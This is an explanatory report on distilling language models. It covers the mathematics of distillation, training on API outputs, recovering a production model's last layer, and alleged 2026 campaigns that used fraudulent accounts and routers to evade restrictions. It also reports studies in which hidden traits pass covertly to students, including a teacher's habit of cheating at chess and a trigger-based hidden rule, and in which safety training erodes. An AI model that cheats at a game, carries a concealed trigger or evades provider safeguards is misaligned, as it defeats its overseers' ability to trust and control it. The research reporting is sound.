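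A few instances of a model are enough for some harmful purposes. A criminal group looking for a flaw in one company's software, or someone seeking help with a weapon, doesn't have to serve a million customers. Two eight-chip servers running at only a sixth of the estimated efficiency would still generate about 1,000 tokens per second, enough for 50 sessions at once. A national chip shortage does little to prevent a purchase of 16 chips.

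Other uses depend heavily on scale. An attacker looking for flaws in thousands of programs can search more of them with more chips, and a government that wants to read an entire population's messages needs a very large number of chips. AI research may need the most. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on around eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power. If DeepSeek stole the assistant's weights, it could run the assistant only at a fraction of that scale.

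Chip shortages therefore protect a country's economic and scientific lead better than they protect the public from a small group with a dangerous model. Even that lead is only partly protected, because companies can rent accelerators abroad or smuggle them in, as an American official has accused Moonshot of doing. A capable model can also help its holder get more work out of the same chips. scaling01 places Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 on a test of writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently an accelerator runs.

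## Training a new model on another model's outputs

Someone with only API access to a model can train a new model on its answers. This is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and architecture.

Researchers first used the method to make models smaller. *KDFP* (2026) traces it to a 2006 paper by Buciluă and colleagues, who trained a small model on synthetic data produced with the help of a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked at Google, where the most accurate systems were often too slow and expensive to offer to many users.

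### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A network that sorts pictures into classes first calculates a score for each class. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton and his co-authors used a version with an adjustable temperature, *T*:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score for class *i*, *q*ᵢ is its probability, and the sum covers all the classes. Models normally run at *T* = 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

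Suppose that for a photograph of a BMW, a teacher model gives "car" a score of 4, "garbage truck" 2 and "carrot" 0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63, so the probability of "car" is 54.6 / 63, or 0.87.

| Class | Correct label | Teacher's score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
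| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A student trained only on the correct label learns that the picture shows a car. If it is also trained on the teacher's smaller probabilities, it learns that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which helps it with pictures it has never seen. A well-trained teacher is usually far more confident than the one in this example. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. Probabilities that small have almost no effect on training at *T* = 1, so the researchers raised the temperature to increase that effect.

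The student trains on the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels together. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), slightly simplified, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

*L* = α *T*² KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + (1 − α) CE(*y*, *q*₁).

The first part compares the teacher's probabilities *p* with the student's probabilities *q*, both at temperature *T*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ), which is zero when the two sets match. The second part, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label *y* at *T* = 1. α sets the relative weight of the two parts, and Hinton's group usually got the best results with much less weight on the labels. Multiplying by *T*² compensates for the higher temperature, which reduces the first part's effect on the student's weights by about the same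 factor.

Suppose the student's scores for the BMW are 3, 2 and 1. At *T* = 2 its probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The divergence from the teacher is 0.060, and multiplying by *T*² gives 0.24. At *T* = 1 the student's probability for "car" is 0.67, so the second part is −ln 0.67, or 0.41. With α = 0.9 the total is 0.26. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the score for "car" and lower the other two. It lowers "carrot" the most, because that probability is furthest above the teacher's.

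In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's probabilities at *T* = 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number that made it choose 3 too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

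### When the API returns only text

For a language model, the classes are the tokens that could come next, and there may be 100,000 or more of them. The model calculates a probability for each, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. An API customer usually sees the chosen tokens but not the probabilities of the others.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out what this does to the mathematics. The chosen token counts as having probability one and every other token zero, which turns the divergence into the cross-entropy. Distillation then becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

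*L* = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to each of the teacher's tokens after reading everything before it. In the BMW example, the student would see "car" and nothing about trucks or carrots.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" would be a better name than "distillation" for training on another model's outputs, because APIs don't provide the information that the 2015 distillation method needs. That is broadly right, although some APIs return scores for a few of the most likely tokens.

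A copier starts with an existing base model, often an open-weight one, because a few thousand answers can't teach an untrained network to read and write. The copier then chooses prompts that exercise the desired ability. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this selection, though the teacher there was another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B. The Qwen team kept problems in mathematics, programming and science that had answers it could check. It dropped those that an older model could solve without writing out its reasoning, since a student model could learn to guess the answers.

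Next the teacher answers each prompt, usually several times, and the copier throws out the bad answers. The Qwen team removed answers that had a wrong result, heavy repetition, obvious guessing, a summary that contradicted the reasoning, or inappropriately mixed languages. It also removed answers too similar to questions it was saving for tests. Where the teacher kept failing, people checked the answers by hand. Filtering by result doesn't catch answers that reach the right number through a faulty argument.

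The fine-tuning can be small. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained student models on 4,000 teacher answers with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

Many developers continue with reinforcement learning on new problems whose results a program can check. The Qwen team kept the earlier fine-tuning short to leave the model room to improve at this stage. The team used 3,995 problems, and over 170 training steps its largest model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent.

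The student model no longer needs a teacher during reinforcement learning, but training it takes many more chips. Interconnects points out that most of the computing goes to generating attempts, which the student has to do itself. Text bought from another company's model can't replace those attempts.

### From o1 to Qwen

OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. Ten weeks later, a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that it had used distillation to train a comparable model for competition mathematics. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments whose numbers are easy to mix up.

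For the first experiment, the researchers collected difficult olympiad problems and kept those with numerical answers, leaving out proofs and problems that depended on a picture. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that was already strong in mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on ordinary solutions that an OpenAI model other than o1 had rewritten in smaller steps, to prepare it to produce long solutions. They then fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1, and used no reinforcement learning at any stage.

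The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. An early version of o1, o1-preview, solved 12, but a lead of one problem could easily be luck. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) identifies the teacher as the smaller o1-mini, not o1-preview. o1-mini solved 21 problems, so the student remained well behind its teacher. The published comparison omits Qwen2.5-Math-72B's score before the training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result came from o1.

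The second experiment tested whether training on mathematical solutions would change how a model handles other subjects. Huang and colleagues picked from the o1 material about 5,000 solutions in which the model reviewed and questioned its own work. They had these translated into Chinese, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on the combined 10,750 examples in both languages.

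| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions adapted from Auto-J | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions adapted from LIMA | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Chinese questions containing a false hint | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Other Chinese factual questions from the same test | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Safety questions from WildSafety | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student picked up habits from the solutions, such as checking a question's assumptions before answering, and these helped outside mathematics. It didn't learn facts from them, since they contained hardly any. It also started writing as if it were using a search engine, which it didn't have, and made up the results. The lower WildSafety score fits the pattern in which fine-tuning for a harmless purpose weakens earlier safety training, though the student's score on another of the three safety tests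 rose slightly. Three experts graded only 100 planning answers in all, and may have partly rewarded length and good organisation.

### Why worked solutions teach more than results

If the answer to a problem is 21, a student model that sees only the answer has one or two tokens to learn from. It has to learn how to get from the question to 21 without seeing the steps, and memorising the question and answer would reduce the training loss just as well. A reasoning trace of 8,000 tokens gives it 8,000 predictions to practise, each of which depends on the steps already written. Most of those steps are easy on their own. The student can later solve a new problem by writing similar steps instead of producing the whole calculation at once.

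A trace also includes steps that a tidy solution leaves out, such as a wrong approach, the point where the model identifies the mistake, and its next attempt. Huang and colleagues selected their 5,000 solutions for containing such steps. However, they used text that o1 had written for its users, because OpenAI hides the original traces.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much a student model learns from different kinds of teacher output. They made the teacher by fine-tuning a very small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, which raised its score from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. The students started from the same model without that training. A student trained on the teacher's few highest token scores gained 12 percent of the teacher's improvement, one trained on the scores for every token gained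 56 percent, and one trained on the teacher's written solutions gained 96 percent.

The second student's result is the most surprising, because its probabilities had come 99 percent of the way to the teacher's but it had gained little more than half of the skill. This is probably because the students in the first two groups were trained on the teacher's scores only for the text of the prompts, not for worked solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that text is better than probabilities in general, and it doesn't compare full solutions with bare results. It does suggest that an API that hides the scores but returns complete solutions still provides most of what a student needs, at least when teacher and student are as closely related as these two were.

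### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on finished solutions gets examples of how to continue after a good step, but not after one of its own mistakes. When it makes an error that the teacher never made, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further errors more likely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result from research on imitation that, in the worst case, the total harm from small errors grows with the square of the number of steps, so a solution ten times as long can suffer a hundred times the harm.

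On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own attempts, with the teacher model scoring each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses chess to compare this with other training methods. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing while a grandmaster grades every move.

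For each token that the student wrote, the algorithm calculates

*r* = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, *r* is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely in that position. If the teacher gives it 0.9, *r* is +0.6 and the token becomes more likely. The teacher only has to process the attempt once to calculate these probabilities, which takes much less computation than generating a solution.

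In one of the company's examples, a small Qwen model was asked how many ice cubes would be left whole in a hot frying pan, and it treated the question as pure arithmetic. A larger Qwen model, acting as teacher, gave the lowest scores to the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written.

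The Qwen team tried both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation on a model that scored 55.0 percent on the AIME after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab then used on-policy distillation to take a similar model from 60 to 70 percent, and estimated that ordinary distillation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computing. The company extrapolated that estimate from its earlier results, and it sells the training service it used. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that the method works, listing three Chinese model families whose developers have adopted it: Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5.

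The teacher can also mislead the student, because it is given text that it would not have written. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a teacher gets worse at finishing a solution correctly as the student's part gets longer.

This kind of scoring also requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens it did not generate, so it suits a company working with its own models or open weights. A teacher that returns only text can still comment on a student's attempt. *EvoOPD* (2026) uses such comments as training material and finds that the most useful kind of comment changes as the student improves. Other methods turn the teacher's judgment into a single reward for the whole attempt, which gives the student much less to learn from than a score for each token.

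### Recovering parameters

Distillation reproduces a model's behavior without revealing its weights. Hinton and his colleagues thought people had been slow to explore the method because they equated a network's knowledge with its parameter values. The researchers preferred to think of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of a different size or design could also learn.

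Outsiders have recovered the parameters of simple models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied services from Amazon and BigML that trained small predictive models for customers and answered queries with them. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. A model with *d* inputs therefore has *d* + 1 unknown numbers. Each precise probability supplies one equation, and with enough equations an outsider can solve for the unknowns using ordinary algebra.

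Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. They matched one Amazon model on every input they tested after 650 queries, which took 70 seconds, and a second model after 1,485. Two decision trees on BigML, which needed a different technique, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The obvious defence was to return only the predicted class, without its probability. For several kinds of model, the attack then needed up to a hundred times as many queries, but the researchers could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 percent of inputs.

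A language model has billions of parameters in many layers, and no comparable method has recovered a whole one. By 2024, the most anyone had recovered was a single layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token. The recovered version differed from the original by an unknown mathematical transformation. The researchers also learned how many internal numbers the layer takes in, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI had never confirmed.

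OpenAI had given permission for the work. The researchers also found the corresponding number for the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, but kept it secret at OpenAI's request. They did not try to recover that model's whole last layer, which they estimated would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards to make the attack harder or more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. In the largest LLaMA model, the same layer has about 262 million numbers (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4 percent of the total. They also saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because the calculations there aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes the barrier to how little the outputs reveal about the deeper layers, rather than to the lack of a known method.

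## How much ability the student model gains

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) concluded that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its style but little of its knowledge. They had trained their own students to check claims made for earlier ones. In early 2023 many people believed that distillation transferred nearly all of a model's ability. Developers had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on answers from ChatGPT, and the group behind one such model, Vicuna, claimed that it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

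### Style without the knowledge

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes student models trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online, so the researchers did not need an API account. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of these conversations. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated around 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

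Standard tests gave a very different result. One of them, Natural Questions, asks for facts that appear in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Training material | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

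Imitating ChatGPT broadly made the students worse at this test, while imitating it on one narrow task closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT. Answer format may explain part of both changes, because the test expects a few words and a student trained on conversations tends to reply in paragraphs.

The students easily copied ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time, while the most heavily trained student did so 81 percent of the time. ChatGPT used a list only 83 percent of the time when it answered those questions again. The students also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone, which probably misled the crowd workers. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one student wrote a well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

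Gudibande and colleagues explained this by arguing that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Imitating a better-informed teacher may train a student to guess. They expected better base models to bring larger gains than more ChatGPT answers would, and in their tests a larger base model did help more.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

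In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that these examples contained around 4 billion tokens. That is about 27 times as many as in the largest training set in the 2023 study, and DeepSeek's examples were largely worked solutions instead of conversations.

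The table gives the percentage of problems that R1 and its Qwen students solved. MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than those in the AIME. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
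| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. The largest Qwen student came close to it on all four tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but was less than nine points above guessing on GPQA. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at mathematics, scoring 28.9 percent to 9.3 on the AIME, but GPT-4o was well ahead of it on science and programming. DeepSeek's researchers nonetheless described it as surpassing the best closed models, which they found remarkable for such a small model.

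Scores on a test as short as the AIME vary a lot. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran one reasoning model on the 2024 AIME many times and recorded scores from 60 to 80 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter student, *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 46.5 percent where DeepSeek reported 55.5. The same paper also tested the student on the 2026 AIME, where it scored 43.1 percent. The student was released a year before that test, so it can't have memorised the answers. Its base model scored 0.2 percent, but base models often fail to present answers in the form a test requires, so the comparison exaggerates how much mathematics the student learned.

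### What the base model already knew

The students already had some ability before distillation. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports that Alibaba's ordinary chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model solved 49 percent of GPQA Diamond and 84 percent of MATH, but only 27 percent of the AIME. The R1 student scored 13 points higher than that version on GPQA Diamond, 10 points higher on MATH and 46 points higher on the AIME. The AIME, where the gain was largest, depends the most of the three on long, careful working and the least on knowledge of facts.

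Differences between base models support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's largest student, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 65.2 percent on GPQA, higher than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, but 70.0 percent on the AIME, slightly lower than the Qwen student. A larger model can store more scientific facts, and Alibaba had trained the Qwen models heavily on mathematics.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could develop the same ability on its own. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no solutions from R1. This model solved 47.0 percent of the AIME, against 72.6 percent for the student, and 55.0 percent of GPQA, against 62.1 percent. The student scored higher on every test. To rule out reasoning traces in the pre-training data, DeepSeek did another run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from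 August 2024, before OpenAI had released the first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3 percent, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 percent. The base model therefore already had some of the ability, and rewards alone could bring it out.

Finding good solutions takes much more computation than copying them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, purely by reinforcement learning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 attempts, for a total of about 5.3 million. The student models needed only the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had selected.

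DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone might never match distilled ones. Two months later, Alibaba weakened that conclusion with QwQ-32B, which is the same size as the model DeepSeek had tested. Alibaba trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, after some initial fine-tuning, and it scored 79.5 percent on the AIME, a mathematics exam. Distillation looks like the cheaper way to reach a given level, though not the only one.

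### When a stronger teacher does not help

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's quality depends on its size, its training data and its teacher. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their measure of quality was the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of ordinary web text, so a lower number is better. In simplified notation, they found

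*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *G* (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ.

*L*ₛ is the student's loss, *L*ₜ the teacher's, *N* the number of parameters in the student, and *D* the number of tokens it learns from. *A*, *B*, α, β and γ are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. *G* increases as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have reached through ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect *L*ₛ only through *L*ₜ.

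With a very large student and unlimited data, the part in brackets shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. With a small student, a better teacher reduces *L*ₜ but also increases *G*. Suppose a new teacher has a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.4, but the second term grows from 0.30 to 0.55. The student's loss then rises from 2.70 to 2.75, so the better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The student can't represent everything the stronger teacher does, and Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's probabilities differed more from the teacher's as the teacher improved. Larger students therefore learn best from stronger teachers.

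In the same experiments, ordinary pre-training always caught up with distillation when given enough data and computing power. Distillation saved resources only when the data or computing power used was below a limit that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A copier meets the second condition, since another company has already paid for the teacher. But the students in these experiments were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which an API customer normally can't see, and they were tested on predicting web text, which is a different task from solving problems. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of these effects in a copier's project than their size.

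A model's test scores don't seem to fully predict how well it teaches reasoning. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to assemble training sets of worked solutions. They found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the target reasoning tests. The capacity gap may be part of the reason, but QwQ-32B also comes from the same family as the Qwen student, and its solutions may have been easier to learn from.

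Collecting up to 16 answers to each question helped, but removing wrong answers made no significant difference. The second result is surprising given how much filtering Alibaba did for Qwen3, though a long solution with a wrong final answer may still contain many useful steps. The final 7-billion-parameter student was trained on 1.2 million examples and beat DeepSeek's student of the same size by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

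When the non-profit Ai2 was building Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, it first fine-tuned the model and then found that further training on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B made it worse. Ai2 then paired each of those answers with a poorer one from a much smaller Qwen model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better of the two, which improved it. Apparently, a teacher's answers can still improve a student when paired with worse ones, even after imitating them has stopped helping.

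### Can distillation make up for a shortage of chips?

Distillation may matter most to a company with much less computing power than its competitors. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It tentatively concludes that distillation may reduce the computing a company needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fivefold, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still have the equivalent of only half.

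The estimate is based on three comparisons. On GPQA, R1's student models matched conventionally trained models that had used several times as much pre-training compute, and on MATH they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. Olmo 3 used a sixth as many training tokens as comparable models. OpenAI's "mini" models appear to be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

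None of these figures measures quite the right thing, as the essay largely admits. A saving in tokens or parameters doesn't convert neatly into computing saved, and the result depends heavily on the test, as the difference between MATH and GPQA shows. Olmo 3's training included many improvements besides distillation, so Epoch treats its sixfold saving as an upper limit. Epoch also says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, whereas Ai2's announcement claimed only to have narrowed the gap. Outsiders have to guess the size of OpenAI's models from their speed. Votes for the better answer can mislead, because the same kind of evidence made the imitation models of 2023 look as good as ChatGPT. According to Epoch, the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall.

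One of its errors makes the case for distillation look weaker than it is. According to a footnote, R1's students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples. An API customer who could see the complete solutions would have had the same training material.

Leading companies also distil their own models, as OpenAI's mini models show, so some of the saving goes to them and doesn't help a follower. Epoch's estimate is reasonable for a company that wants a model with broad abilities, but the saving could be far larger for a single subject such as competition mathematics.

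### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also pick up traits the copier never wanted. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output, then fine-tuned a student on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before.

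The trait passed to the student when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) sets out the mathematical result behind this. If the two begin with identical weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, whatever the text is about. In a different model, the weight at the same position does a different job, so there is no reason to expect the trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a love of cats, dogs or tigers would pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction and found no transfer. A Qwen student trained by a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training.

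Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction instead of all the weights. In one series in which they varied the width of that correction, the student named the wolf 8.9 percent of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4 percent of the time at a width of 32, but only 10.3 percent at 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The student that reached 50.4 percent had received the same opening instruction in training and testing, and without that instruction the figure fell to 12.9 percent.

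Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile but real. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, even when training changed all its weights. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, went further and tested whether skills could pass this way:

| What the teacher had | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
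|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct | 95.2% correct |
| A tendency to cheat at chess against a computer | cheated in 10.9% of games | 58.3% | 100% |
| A hidden rule to answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | – | followed it 23.5% of the time | – |

The letter-counting student learned from the teacher's answers to general instructions, with everything about letters and spelling removed. The other two students learned only from numbers. In the hardest test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The student's predictions accounted for 38 percent of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's and 27 percent for a simple straight-line formula.

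That student was given the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When Dubiński and colleagues gave another student only the text, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about their content. A company that copies a competitor's model through an API usually lacks both the probabilities and the competitor's base model, so it has little reason to expect hidden traits to transfer. The risk is greater for a developer that trains new versions of its own model on the outputs of old ones, or for anyone whose teacher and student models come from the same open-weight model.

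### Safeguards that do not pass

Student models can acquire a teacher's caution from ordinary training examples. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic and learned to decline some requests the way ChatGPT did, because the training conversations included such replies.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, a study from December 2025, the student imitated a medical model, Meditron-7B, well on ordinary questions. But it gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 66 percent for Meditron and 46 percent for the student's base model before training. Meditron was not a very safe teacher, so the study provides little evidence about students of well-protected models. The comparison with the base model is more informative, because it shows that the model lost much of its caution while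 learning harmless medical material.

Protection that a provider adds outside the model can't pass to a student. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 percent of them by itself, and to 8.5 percent with the separate checks that DeepSeek uses in its own service.

### Which abilities need the student's own training

A thousand examples can be enough for some abilities. Muennighoff's group fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 solutions from R1, while DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its student of the same size. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) tested both. On the GPQA science questions, the model trained on 1,000 examples scored 62.1 percent and DeepSeek's scored 59.6, a difference of about five questions. The base model presumably knew most of the science already and needed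 only to learn to reason at length. Hard mathematics took far more training examples. On the AIME, the model trained on 1,000 examples scored 43.3 percent and DeepSeek's scored 83.3.

A student model therefore easily picks up a teacher's style, answer format, habit of checking its work and skill at a narrow task. It also easily gains much of the teacher's ability in mathematics and programming if the copier has a strong base model and can obtain several hundred thousand solutions. Broad factual knowledge does not transfer as easily. The student in the earlier o1 experiment did not improve on short factual questions, and a copier who wants that knowledge has to pre-train a larger model or find one that somebody else has pre-trained.

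To do long tasks with tools, such as repairing a large program, the student probably also needs its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects that companies with few chips will have to build practice environments and do this training themselves. Distillation also can't give a student an ability its teacher lacks. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model. To become good at software engineering, a student of R1 would have had to learn from another teacher or by practising.

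## The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In 2026 American companies and the US government accused six Chinese companies of evading such rules to distil American models on a large scale. The accusers hold the account records behind these claims but have published very little of them.

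The dispute began with DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. OpenAI privately raised concerns shortly afterwards, and on 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI as complaining of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and claiming to have detected new, disguised methods of collecting answers. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had evaded its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid the source of their requests. In written testimony to the same committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations.

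### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has given the most detailed numbers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 10 June the company wrote to two senators about a larger campaign. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext (2026), Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

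| Accused | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What the operators wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba-linked operators | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

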